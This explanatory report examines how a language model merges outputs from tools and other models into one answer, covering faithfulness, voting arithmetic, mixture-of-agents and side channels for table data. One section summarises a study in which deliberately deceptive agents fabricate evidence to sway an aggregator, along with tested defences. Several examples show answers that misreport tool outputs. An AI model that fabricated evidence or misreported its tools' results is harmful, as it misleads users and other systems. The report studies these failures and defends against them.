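# Whether a language model faithfully combines several tool outputs into one answer

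## How a language model combines several tool outputs into one answer

Many AI systems answer a request by sending parts of it to other programs. One program might search a set of documents, another might look up a row in a database, and another might be a small neural network that only finds objects in pictures. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) then reads their results and writes one reply, which is normally all the user sees. The reply can be wrong because the model misreported good results or because it repeated bad ones word for word.

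In this report, a component is any tool, specialist model or subordinate agent whose output goes into the final answer. Its output may be a table, a label with a probability, a passage of text or an error message. The aggregator is the language model that writes the final answer from the component outputs. An aggregator that also divides the task and assigns the parts is called an orchestrator.

Developers build such systems because one source often can't answer the question. If an employee asks who owns a software feature and when it is due, for example, the owner may be in the specification and the date in the task tracker. *Orbit AI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions using a small made-up workplace with 3 documents, 16 tasks and 16 chat messages. On the 32 held-out questions that needed at least two sources, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 84.38% with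 tools for all three sources and 40.63% with the documents alone.

### HuggingGPT's four stages

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, connected ChatGPT to hundreds of specialist models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In one of the paper's demonstrations, which goes through all four stages, a user supplies a picture and asks what the animal is and what it is doing.

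In the first stage, task planning, ChatGPT turns the request into a structured list of tasks. Each task has a type, an identifying number, a list of the tasks it depends on, and its inputs. For the animal picture, the list has three tasks: classifying the image, asking a model that answers questions about images "What is the animal doing?", and writing a caption. None of these tasks depends on another. When a task needs an earlier result, the plan holds a placeholder, which the system replaces with the real file or text once it exists.

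Next, in the model selection stage, the system ranks the Hugging Face models of the right type by number of downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into a prompt, and ChatGPT picks one. In the task execution stage, the system runs the chosen models, in parallel where it can, and collects their outputs.

In the last stage, response generation, ChatGPT combines the results into one answer. Its prompt contains the user's request, the plan, the chosen models and their results. Its instructions are to answer the request first, then describe the process and show the results in the first person, and to admit failure if the results are empty.

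Those results are structured data. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with pixel coordinates, a label and a score. In one demonstration, one box spans pixels 4 to 297 across and 213 to 372 down, with the label "giraffe" and a score of 0.969. A classifier returns several labels with a probability for each. ChatGPT reads all of this as text and writes prose. No other part of the system compares the numbers or resolves conflicts between models. Shen and colleagues nonetheless described the outcome as "providing a reliable decision with a confidence level".

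### What the 2023 evaluation measured

The paper prints the component outputs next to several of the answers, so readers can check the claim in those cases. For the animal picture, the classifier returned "tiger" at 0.886. The question-answering model returned "sitting" at 0.829 and "laying down" at 0.739. The captioner returned "a brown and white striped zebra laying on a rock". ChatGPT answered with 88% confidence that the animal was a tiger and 77.8% confidence that it was laying down.

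The answer reports the 88% accurately, but its 77.8% matches no number in the printed outputs. It also omits the zebra and "sitting", even though "sitting" had the higher score. Both choices have some support, since the classifier gave "tiger" a fairly high score and the caption also described the animal as laying down. But a user who read only the answer would not know that the system had made any choices.

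In another demonstration, the answer gives the giraffe's score as 0.998 instead of 0.969. In yet another, ChatGPT reports eight objects in an airport photo, which matches the eight boxes the detector returned. The researchers picked these examples to show the system working, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But they do show that an answer can state a "confidence level" that no component produced.

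Shen and colleagues evaluated the planning stage in detail. For the final response, human raters judged whether the system had succeeded on 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 controlling the system, the success rate was 63.08%. This figure doesn't separate failures caused by bad plans, poor choices of model, specialist models that got the picture wrong, and answers that misreported good results. Nobody tested separately whether the response matched the model outputs, so no measurement supported the word "reliable".

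GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its success rate is no guide to how current models perform. The gap in measurement has lasted longer. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the benchmarks for tool-using models and found that most still grade the choice of tool and its inputs, but not the final response.

Grading only the tool calls can miss many errors in the final answer. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (2026), a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made perfect tool calls in 64 workflows, yet 17 of the 64 final responses were not fully accurate. The paper presents this as an example of tools limiting how accurate the answers can be, which is plausible for software that measures brain scans. But the count alone doesn't show whether the tools or the model caused the errors, because a tool that returned a wrong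 volume and a model that miscopied a correct one would both lower the score.

### The answer as a function of its inputs

To pull those two cases apart it helps to write the last step down:

y = f(q, s, z1, …, zn)

Here y is the answer, q is the user's query, s is the developer's instructions, z1 to zn are the component outputs, and the function f is the aggregator. The same inputs to f can produce different answers, because language models usually pick their words partly by chance. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, ran every test case ten times for this reason.

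The function also contains facts that the language model learned in training, so a statement in y may come from none of the z's. A z may also be a failure, and the aggregator still has to write something. The failure is signalled if the tool reports the error, and unsignalled if the tool returns an empty or corrupted value with a message of success.

The formula doesn't specify what f should do when the outputs conflict, or how it should compare a probability from one model with a probability from another. *Agent-centric Information Access* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) lists these as unsolved research questions, along with how to merge several responses and how to credit the models behind them. Some designs handle part of this separately from writing the answer. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a medical AI system in which each specialist's findings come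 with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system computes a conflict score for how far each specialist departs from the rest. HuggingGPT had no comparable step, and ChatGPT weighed the outputs as it wrote the answer.

### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful if the tool outputs support it and correct if it is true, so it can be one without the other. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had human annotators label answer sentences on both counts, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates these with an invented example in which a stock database returns "12 chairs".

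| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| The output supports it | Faithful and correct. The warehouse holds 12 chairs; the answer gives 12. | Faithful but incorrect. The warehouse holds 9; the answer gives 12. |
| The output does not support it | Unfaithful but correct. The warehouse holds 9; the answer gives 9. | Unfaithful and incorrect. The warehouse holds 12; the answer gives 15. |

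The two wrong answers in the right-hand column need different fixes. When the answer gives 12 and the warehouse holds 9, someone has to fix the database, and improving how the model reads it won't help. When the answer gives 15, the database was fine and the model misreported it. A test that checks only correctness marks both wrong without distinguishing the causes. It also gives full marks to the answer "9", where the model departed from the database and was right, perhaps for a good reason or by luck.

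It can be hard to decide which row a case belongs in. Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that has to work out when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The model answers 1949, the publication date in its source document, but Orwell wrote the book in 1948. They treat this as a model relying too heavily on an accurate but misleading source. A stricter reader could object that the answer was also unfaithful, because the document never gave a date of writing. The classification depends largely on how much inference from "published" to "written" one accepts as support.

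A response can also be faithful without answering the user's question. In Gupta and colleagues' scoring, a model that properly admits it lacks the evidence can count as faithful but still score zero for correctness if the answer existed somewhere in the workplace.

### Contradictions, additions and omissions

An answer is unfaithful if it contains a contradiction, which is a statement that conflicts with a component output, or an unsupported addition, which is a statement that no component output backs. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference precisely for quiz questions that come with reference answers. Let R be the reference and c a single claim in the model's answer. If R implies that c is false, c is a contradiction. If R implies neither c nor its falsehood, c is unsupported, which is a less serious fault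 because R may have no bearing on c. A strict test of faithfulness fails the answer in both cases. A test of correctness fails it only if c conflicts with R or is a specific factual claim that turns out false. The two tests therefore give different results when the answer adds a true detail that R lacks.

Extending this to several tools requires care because their outputs can conflict. If one output implies four people and another implies three, pooling them gives contradictory premises, which in ordinary logic imply everything, so every claim would pass. One therefore has to check a claim against each output separately, and one output can then support the claim "there are four people" while another contradicts it. Naming the source avoids this problem. "The detector returned four people" is a claim about the detector's output, so the other tools' outputs don't affect whether it is true.

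In Perez's benchmark, code computes a factual brief about a neighbourhood, a language model answers questions from the brief, and each claim in the answer gets its own label. In one example, the brief for a district of Paris lists 79 restaurants and contains nothing about transit. A made-up answer contradicts the brief by giving "over 90 restaurants", then adds that three metro stations are within easy reach and that the area is in the Marais. Neither addition is supported by the brief, but the Marais claim is true, so Perez labels it "recall" and the metro claim "hallucination". The scheme treats the brief as correct even where it conflicts with the facts, so it has no label for an answer that faithfully repeats a mistake in the brief. That is reasonable for numbers computed by code, but it would not be reasonable for the output of a captioner that mistakes a tiger for a zebra.

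An omission is information that the user needed and a component returned, but that the answer leaves out. Annotators can't mark an omission in the answer's text because the words aren't there. In their dataset of labelled errors, Ivanov and colleagues mark the exact words for contradictions and additions but label omissions only for the answer as a whole. Annotators also have to judge what the user needed. When an assistant confirmed that it had carried out a request but didn't repeat the settings it had used, their annotators could reasonably differ on whether anything was missing.

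Their scheme also has a category for answers that refer to an action no available tool could perform, such as offering to book a table when the system has no way to book one. This is best seen as a kind of unsupported addition, and a risky one, since a user may act on it.

### One photo, four answers

The kinds of error so far describe how an answer relates to the component outputs. Two more describe what happens to a component's own mistake in the final answer. A hidden error is a component's failure or mistake that the reader of the final answer cannot see. An amplified error is one component mistake that produces several wrong statements, or a wrong answer given with more confidence than the component had. A model can hide an error even when it copies its source exactly. For example, if the warehouse holds 9 chairs but the database returns 12 and the model reports 12, the reader can't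 see the mistake.

The following case is invented. Three friends are having dinner in front of a large mirror, which shows the reflection of one of them. A user uploads the photo and asks how many people are in it. The system runs three components:

- An object detector returns four boxes with the label "person", at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.58, and one box with the label "mirror". The 0.58 box lies inside the mirror's box.
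- A captioner returns "three friends having dinner in front of a mirror".
- A question-answering model returns "two" at 0.46 and "three" at 0.41.

The right answer is three. An aggregator could report the disagreement:

The tools gave different counts. The object detector marked four people, one with a score of only 0.58. The caption mentioned three friends. The question-answering model ranked "two" first with a score of 0.46, just ahead of "three" at 0.41.

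Every statement here has the support of the output it names. The user, who wanted a number, has been handed some homework.

Or the aggregator could hide the disagreement:

> There are four people in the photo.

The detector's output supports this answer, but the other two outputs contradict it. The answer is false, and a reader has no way to suspect that. If the model had written "There are three people in the photo", the answer would have been true, but it would have looked equally trustworthy and the reader still wouldn't have known that the tools disagreed.

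A worse answer amplifies the detector's mistake:

> Four friends are having dinner together, as both the detector and the caption confirm. They must have booked a table for four.

One doubtful detection has led to a wrong count, a false statement about the caption and a booking that appears in none of the tool outputs. The answer also presents the fourth person as confirmed twice, although the detector gave that person a confidence of only 0.58.

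Finally, the aggregator could correct the mistake:

> Three people. The detector also marked a fourth, at 0.58, but that box lies inside the mirror, so it is probably a reflection.

This answer is true, and it shows the reader both the detector's output and the reason for setting it aside. It leaves out the question-answering model's "two", which a strict grader might count as an omission. The correction also rests on an inference that could be wrong. If the "mirror" were really a window with a waiter behind it, the same reasoning would wrongly exclude a real fourth person, though the user could notice the mistake by looking at the photo.

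A program can combine tool outputs by a fixed rule instead of having a language model weigh them. *ORCA* (Yu, 2025) gives such a rule for combining a detector with a captioning model on yes-or-no questions. The answer is "yes" whenever the detector returns "yes", "no" if both return "no", and "unclear" otherwise. Yu favours the detector because detectors are less prone to invent objects. For the dinner photo and the question "Is there a fourth person?", the rule would wrongly return "yes". But the error would be the same every time, and anyone could read the rule to see why, whereas there may be no written rule to consult when a language model weighs the outputs.

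Researchers and developers hold three views on how a model should combine tool outputs. The first is that the model should weigh the outputs itself. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) takes this further by training a chest X-ray agent to learn from experience which of its tools to believe. The second is that tool data, such as a table or a figure, should go directly to the user's screen so that the model never rewrites it. The third is that the model should have to state what each tool returned. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) tested a small version of this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by requiring the model to declare, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded.

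## The case for letting the model weigh and merge the outputs

Letting a model weigh tool outputs can introduce mistakes that copying them to the screen would avoid. The argument for accepting that risk is that several imperfect sources together often contain a better answer than any one of them gives. How much better depends on whether the sources are wrong on the same questions, which is easiest to see in a simple vote.

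### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three components answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such components it would be right 94.2% of the time.

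If the three components always fail on the same questions, the vote is still right 80% of the time, and two of them add nothing. A vote can even do worse than its members. Suppose each of the three possible pairs fails together on a different tenth of the questions, and there are no other mistakes. Each component is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. But the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority vote is never wrong more than twice as often as its average voter.

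Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the answers of 15 models to multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Counting heads therefore overstates the evidence. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the effective number of independent votes from n related models is

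n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten models with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 votes. Adding more voters doesn't fix this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's error as the result of a hidden score that is partly shared with the other models. If each model is right 80% of the time and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, its formula implies that even an unlimited number of voters would be right only about 88% of the time. Three independent ones would do slightly better.

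Developers can choose a varied group of models to vote, but the gains are small. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared varied groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to reach a majority.

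A system of tools has an advantage here because a database and an object detector, for example, are unlikely to fail on the same requests. But such tools rarely answer the same question, so their outputs often can't be combined by voting.

Picking one answer can waste information too. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026), on biomedical question answering, gives an example in which a question has two correct items and each of two models finds a different one. Returning either model's answer unchanged gives the user only one of the correct items, while joining the two lists gives both. But the joined list also includes every wrong item from either model, so someone or something still has to judge what to keep.

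### Mixture-of-agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, had language models weigh and merge the outputs of other models. Their system uses six open models and no extra training. Each model first answers the user's request on its own. The system then pastes all six answers and the original request into a new prompt for a second layer of models, each of which writes a new answer. In the last layer, a single aggregator reads the second layer's answers and writes the reply.

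The prompt includes a warning that some of the information in the answers "may be biased or incorrect" and an instruction to write a refined, accurate reply that does more than copy them. The aggregator gets no scores for the other models and no rule for settling conflicts, much like ChatGPT in HuggingGPT.

The researchers tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests. A GPT-4-based evaluator compares each answer with one written by an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is the share of comparisons the system wins, corrected for answer length. The mixture scored 65.1%. GPT-4o, the leading single model at the time, scored 57.5%, and the best model in the mixture, WizardLM, scored 51.3% alone.

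The aggregator did more than select one of the six answers. When the researchers told the same model only to pick the best one, its picks scored well below the merged answers. The merged answers also shared more wording with the original answers that the evaluator rated highly, which suggests that the aggregator could partly distinguish good answers from bad ones.

But this skill varied a lot between models. In a two-layer version with the same six proposers, Qwen1.5-110B scored 61.3% as aggregator, Llama-3-70B scored 45.0% and dbrx-instruct scored 41.5%. Both weaker aggregators did worse than WizardLM, one of the proposers, did alone, so a user would have been better off reading WizardLM's answer.

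### Many models or one good one

Wang and colleagues concluded that variety among the proposers helps, because answers from six different models scored 61.3%, against 56.7% for six answers from one model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when the single model was chosen well. Six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, scored 65.7% when merged by the same aggregator, against 59.1% for the mixture. The earlier paper's results are consistent with this, since its system scored 63.8% with WizardLM as proposer.

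To find out why, Li and colleagues tried about 70 combinations of proposers and sampling settings on each of three tests. Quality and variety among the proposers both helped, but quality had the larger effect on all three. On competition maths, an increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of about 4.7 points, while the same increase in variety went with a gain of about 2.8.

They also built a test to favour mixing, which combined general knowledge, code and maths, with one specialist model for each. The best mixture scored 60.04%, barely above the 59.69% from six answers by the best all-round model. Using only the specialist known to suit each question scored 62.73%, so even on this test, choosing the right model worked better than merging answers from several.

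This result applies only to components that can substitute for each other. An assistant can't replace a stock database with six answers from its best language model, for example. When components are interchangeable, adding a weak one for a second opinion may well make the answer worse.

### Training the aggregator

A model that has only been prompted to merge outputs may do it badly. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model to merge. One copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight solutions to a maths problem, and a second copy read all eight and wrote its own solution. They trained the second copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise.

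The choice of examples mattered. In most sets of eight, the majority is already right, which gives the aggregator little practice at recovering a correct minority answer. So the researchers kept every set in which the majority was wrong and added half as many easy ones. The table shows accuracy on two sets of 30 competition problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 35.7% | 22.8% |
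| Majority vote of eight | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Aggregator with a prompt only | 44.9% | 27.9% |
| Trained aggregator | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 61.4% | 44.3% |

With only a prompt, the aggregator did about as well as counting votes. Training put it four to five points above the vote, but much of the gap to the last row remained. The trained aggregator gained most over the vote when few of the eight solutions agreed, and roughly matched it when most did. When the solutions came from a larger model, it beat the vote by only one point on AIME 2025 but by about four on HMMT 2025.

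In one problem, the task was to count the amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents for which always taking the largest coin that fits gives the fewest coins, using coins of 1, 10 and 25 cents. Only one of the eight solutions had the right answer, 610, and the aggregator chose it after comparing the arguments. In a geometry problem, none of the eight solutions was right, but the aggregator worked out the correct answer, 510. Its reasoning includes the remark "I'm not sure", but the solution it then wrote shows no doubt.

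The answer 510 is correct and contradicts every input. This is the best kind of evidence that an aggregator can be right when all its sources are wrong, but here the problem statement contained everything the aggregator needed to redo the work. A model asked to look up how many chairs are in a warehouse can't work out the number from the request. The training rewarded overruling the sources whenever that gave the right answer, and the experiments don't test whether the model would defer to its sources when it has no way to check them.

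One model can learn both to solve problems and to merge solutions. Zhao and colleagues trained a single model on both tasks, and it merged almost as well as the model trained only to merge, scoring 49.4% on AIME 2025. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar training mix of plain problems and prompts that also contain candidate solutions.

### Results from 2026

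Newer versions of mixture-of-agents let the models comment on each other's answers before the merge. *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which, in each layer, five models answer and each writes advice on all five answers, including its own. Every model then revises its answer using the five comments it received, and a summarising model merges the revised answers. This system scored 91.15% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 88.56% for an ordinary mixture of the same models and 73.49% for the best of them alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Merging without comments thus accounts for about 15 of the nearly 18 points gained over the best single model.

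The benefit almost disappears in *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models on seven tests in law, science, medicine, stories and logic, with twelve generations per question for each method. Mixture-of-agents averaged 70.3%, several rounds of debate between the models 69.5%, and a majority vote 69.0%. The mixture's average varied by more than a point between repeated runs, and it used twice as many tokens as the vote. It was clearly better on medical cases (73.3% against 67.7%) but worse on a test of tracking where people in a story believe objects to be (47.1% against 52.0%). The researchers suggest that the models may have led each other into a shared error on the story test.

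The models in these two studies differ greatly in size, which may explain some of the contrast. The type of question probably matters too. The parts of a good answer to an open-ended request can be spread over five drafts, while a multiple-choice question leaves an aggregator little to combine. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this pattern within one system. Picking the best attempt was competitive with writing a new answer on search tasks, where an attempt tends to be plainly right or wrong, but it did much worse on long research reports, because no single attempt had all the good parts.

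### Intersecting and adding

In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) work out mathematically when combining outputs can help. They ask whether combining the outputs of several copies of one model, each with a different prompt, gives the developer something that no single prompt could. They represent an output as a list of numbers, each measuring how much of some property the output has. The developer can steer only towards broad features, and the model may be unable to produce some combinations of properties.

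They study two main ways to combine lists. Intersecting keeps the smaller number in each position, like keeping only the papers on both of two reading lists. Adding takes a weighted sum, like joining the two reading lists.

As an example of intersecting, suppose the third number measures useful content, the first two measure different kinds of error, and the model can't produce useful content without at least as much total error, so x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂. One prompt gives [1, 0, 1] and another gives [0, 1, 1]. Their intersection is [0, 0, 1], which is all useful content, and the model couldn't have produced it under any prompt. The paper's term for this is feasibility expansion. It works because the two copies make different errors, just as the three voters had to.

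Adding solves a different problem. Suppose the developer wants equal amounts of two narrow topics but can only ask for two broad themes. A third topic scores 0.6 on both themes, while an even split between the wanted topics scores only 0.5 on each, so a model asked for both themes will write about the third topic instead. Asking for one theme at a time gives [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0], and averaging these gives the even split the developer wanted, [½, ½, 0]. This is support expansion, because the result covers more topics than either input.

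Intersecting outputs can also help when unwanted content appears only with useful content but always scores better, so no prompt produces the useful part alone. If two outputs have different unwanted parts, intersecting them again leaves only the useful part. The paper calls this binding set contraction.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that a way of combining outputs that uses none of these mechanisms has no benefit, however good or bad the prompts are. They also prove that intersecting never helps if the model has no limits on what it can produce. Adding can still help in that case, because the developer may be unable to describe the wanted output in one prompt. On this account, better models would make cross-checking less useful, but there would still be a reason to divide up the work.

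Their experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows that combining outputs can help, but that the benefit depends on the prompts. They wanted a list of papers covering complexity theory and macroeconomics but limited their prompts to "computer science theory" and "economics". Joining the lists from two prompts gave 43% and 47% on the wanted topics. Under that limit, the closest result from a single prompt was 74% and 0%. A single prompt that named the two narrow topics gave 52% and 51%, so a better prompt would have made combining unnecessary.

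Many tool systems do something like adding, such as taking a feature's owner from one source and its due date from another. Intersecting the outputs would be less helpful for the dinner photo, because the tools give different numbers of people and the answer would leave out the count. The theory also assumes a fixed rule for combining outputs, but a language model may add something that was in none of the lists. The theory covers which outputs a developer can reach, but not whether they are true.

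### What the scores leave out

None of the scores in these experiments measures whether the final answer reports its inputs accurately. AlpacaEval's evaluator compares two finished answers without checking either against the proposals. An aggregator that invented a plausible detail would not be penalised for departing from its inputs, and might score higher if the detail made the answer look fuller. The reward in the maths training depends only on the final answer. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-LLM Text Summarization*, had several models summarise a long document and used a model to select the best summary. They scored the results by word overlap with a reference summary, although they could have checked them against the document.

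Merging prompts differ in how they handle disagreement between candidate answers. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continually training large models, prompts the model to answer as if it were addressing the request directly, without referring to the candidates. Otherwise phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" slip into the reply. The resulting answer is tidier but hides any disagreement between the candidates. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which allows only information stated in the candidates. If the model can't resolve a conflict from the candidates, it must leave the claim out or mark it as uncertain.

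The stricter prompt is closer to what a user of tools needs, but an aggregator that followed it could not have answered 510, since no candidate contained that number. A developer who wants an answer better than every input has to let the model write something the inputs don't support, and then can't detect errors by checking whether the answer agrees with the inputs.

### One bad participant

The mixture-of-agents prompt includes a warning to the aggregator that some inputs may be wrong. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested whether the aggregator can act on that warning, using two layers of three models and a final aggregator. In one task, the aggregator had to answer hard multiple-choice questions about a long passage it never saw. The other models had the passage and the right answer, and argued for that answer without stating it.

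The researchers then made some of the models unreliable in one of two ways. A "promoter" received a wrong answer in place of the right one and argued for it in good faith. An "opposer" argued against the right answer and was allowed to make up evidence. The promoter is the better stand-in for a broken tool, which returns bad data without intent to mislead.

When every supporting model had the whole passage and Llama-3.1-70B was the aggregator, one promoter lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 96.4%, while one opposer lowered it to 87.8%. The accuracy of a smaller 8-billion-parameter aggregator fell further, from 98.2% to 92.4% with a promoter and to 71.8% with an opposer.

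The damage was far greater when each model saw only part of the passage. With Mixtral as the aggregator, the honest system scored 92.8%, and a single opposer in the second layer cut this to 44.3%. Mixtral alone, without the passage, scored 37.9%. This was the most severe case the researchers found, and the opposer was built to deceive, so the result isn't an estimate of how much an ordinary tool failure would lower the score. But the information was divided much as it is in a tool system, where only one component can see the stock database and the others can't contradict it.

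In the same divided setting, leaving out the deceptive model's reply, and with it that model's part of the passage, raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points. The smaller gains came from removing models that were only promoters. A missing output did less harm than a false one, even when the model that produced the false output was mistaken rather than deceptive.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, one deceptive Llama-3.1-405B reduced the system's score from 49.2% to 37.9%, about what the aggregator scores on its own. A stronger aggregator didn't reliably limit the damage from deception. Larger aggregators wrote better answers on this benchmark, but they lost about as much to one deceptive participant as smaller ones did.

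Wolf and colleagues tried four defences, none of which requires knowing which replies are deceptive. Two run the aggregator on different subsets of the replies. One of these then takes a majority vote of the resulting answers, while the other groups the answers by meaning, discards the smaller group and has the aggregator merge the rest. The remaining two defences take less computation because they group the incoming replies instead. One deletes the smaller group before the aggregator runs, and the other gives the aggregator all the replies along with their grouping. The table gives the worst-case accuracy on the passage questions.

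| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Show all replies with their grouping | 55% |
| Vote over subsets | 61% |
| Group the answers from subsets, drop the smaller group | 80% |
| Group the replies, drop the smaller group | 82% |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two defences that drop the smaller group brought the score back to about 50%, fully making up the loss.

These results weaken the case for letting the model do the weighing. The aggregator recovered 11 points when it was shown which replies stood apart from the rest, while a fixed rule that deleted those replies recovered 38. However, the rule works because the deceptive replies are outnumbered, and it would also delete correct replies that were in the minority. On the coin problem, where one solution in eight was right, it could easily have deleted the only correct answer before it reached the aggregator.

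## The case for keeping tool data out of the model's writing

A model that retypes a list of the 74 flights matching a search can't improve the list, but it can introduce mistakes. By contrast, when six models draft answers to one question, an aggregator can sometimes write a better answer than any of the drafts.

A mistake also becomes more likely as the table grows. Suppose a model copies each cell correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. A table with 10 rows and 15 columns has 150 cells, so the chance of copying them all correctly is 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 86%. With 100 rows, the chance falls to 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. To copy the larger table perfectly 99% of the time, the model would have to make no more than about one error per 150,000 cells.

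The alternative is a side channel, which carries tool data to the user's screen without the model rewriting it. On a travel site, for example, the search program can fill in the table of flights while the model writes the sentence above it. The table then matches the search results, no matter how many flights it lists, but any wrong prices in the results will also appear in the table.

### Copying a single answer

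Hoang's *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested the copying step in isolation in a travel-search product. The model received a list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it. It never saw the user's question, so it didn't have to filter or judge the flights.

Hoang ran 50 queries in each of four conditions, for 200 trials in total. In three conditions, the model wrote out the flights as a Markdown table, as JSON (a text format for structured data), or through a feature that forces its output into a set structure. The fourth condition used a side channel instead.

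The three written formats each corrupted 11 to 13% of cells, including wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, without any warning to the user. Forcing the structure didn't help on average, because it guarantees a price column but not correct prices. The formats differed only on the largest tables. The forced structure finished them but took 1.5 times as long, while the other formats silently dropped rows or lost the connection partway.

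The side channel scored 100% and was 3.8 times faster than Markdown. The model could not change the data in this design, which guaranteed the perfect score, so the useful measurement is how much the other formats lost.

### Frozen searches and a computed answer key

The second study covers whole conversations. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) compared two versions of AwardWise, a product that finds flights bookable with loyalty points. In one test conversation, a user searches for flights from Frankfurt to Bangkok, asks for at least two seats, and then asks for only afternoon departures.

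In the re-emitting version, the model's input includes all the flight records. After each request, the model picks out the matching flights and writes a new table. Hoang built this version by restoring the design of the Google sample project that AwardWise was developed from.

The deployed version uses a side channel. The search program stores the records and passes the model only the number of records found and the search terms. When the user asks for afternoon departures, the model translates the request into filter settings, and an ordinary program applies the filter to the stored records and sends the matching rows to the screen. The model still has to interpret the request, but it doesn't write any of the rows the user sees.

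Flight availability changes constantly, so two live searches could return different flights. Hoang therefore saved the results of 408 real searches on 36 routes, 9,809 records in all, and replayed them to both versions.

Frozen results also make it possible to compute the right answer to each request. For every turn (one request and its reply), the test script specifies the filter that the request calls for, and the product's own filter program applies it to the frozen records. Fixed rules determine which table a request refers to. For example, "Show all the morning ones again" refers to the earlier table of morning flights. Hoang dropped the question "Which day is cheapest?" because "cheapest" could refer to the lowest fare or the average fare. The study ran 24 conversations three times in each version, which gave 339 scored turns per version.

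### Scoring a four-row table

Each record has up to 15 scored fields, such as the departure time and the price in points. The scoring program pairs rows in the answer with rows in the answer key by flight number, date and booking source. If the answer has the wrong number of rows, the turn scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of fields that match across the paired rows. A turn counts as fully correct only if it scores 1.

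Suppose a user asks for afternoon flights and the right answer is this invented table, with four fields per row:

| Flight | Departs | Points | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 12:40 | 30,000 | 2 |
| B22 | 13:15 | 42,500 | 4 |
| C31 | 15:05 | 30,000 | 1 |
| D47 | 17:30 | 55,000 | 2 |

Three faulty answers would score as follows.

| What the model writes | Score | Score without the row-count rule |
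|---|---|---|
| All four rows, but with 33,000 points for A10 | 15/16 = 0.94 | 0.94 |
| A10, B22 and C31 only, with every field right | 0 | 12/12 = 1 |
| A10, B22 and C31 with every field right, and a morning flight instead of D47 | 12/12 = 1 | 1 |

The rule penalizes a missing row much more than a wrong price because, Hoang argues, users act on the table they see and can't book D47 if it isn't there. The last answer shows a gap in the metric that Hoang found after submitting the paper. Only paired rows count, so the metric misses a wrong flight if the total is right. Rescoring every turn with a zero for any missing or extra row barely changed the side channel's result and slightly lowered the re-emitting version's.

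Hoang took the row-count rule from the first study. The 11 to 13% of cells counted as corrupted in that study may therefore include correct cells from tables that were missing a row. If so, the model miscopied a smaller share of individual cells.

### What happened as the tables grew

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model AwardWise uses, got 45.7% of turns fully correct when it re-emitted the records and 92.3% with the side channel. Without the row-count rule, the average scores were 82.7% and 98.2%, so many of the failed tables were nearly right. Seeing 70 of 74 flights might be enough for a traveller who wants any reasonable one, but a traveller looking for the cheapest could miss it.

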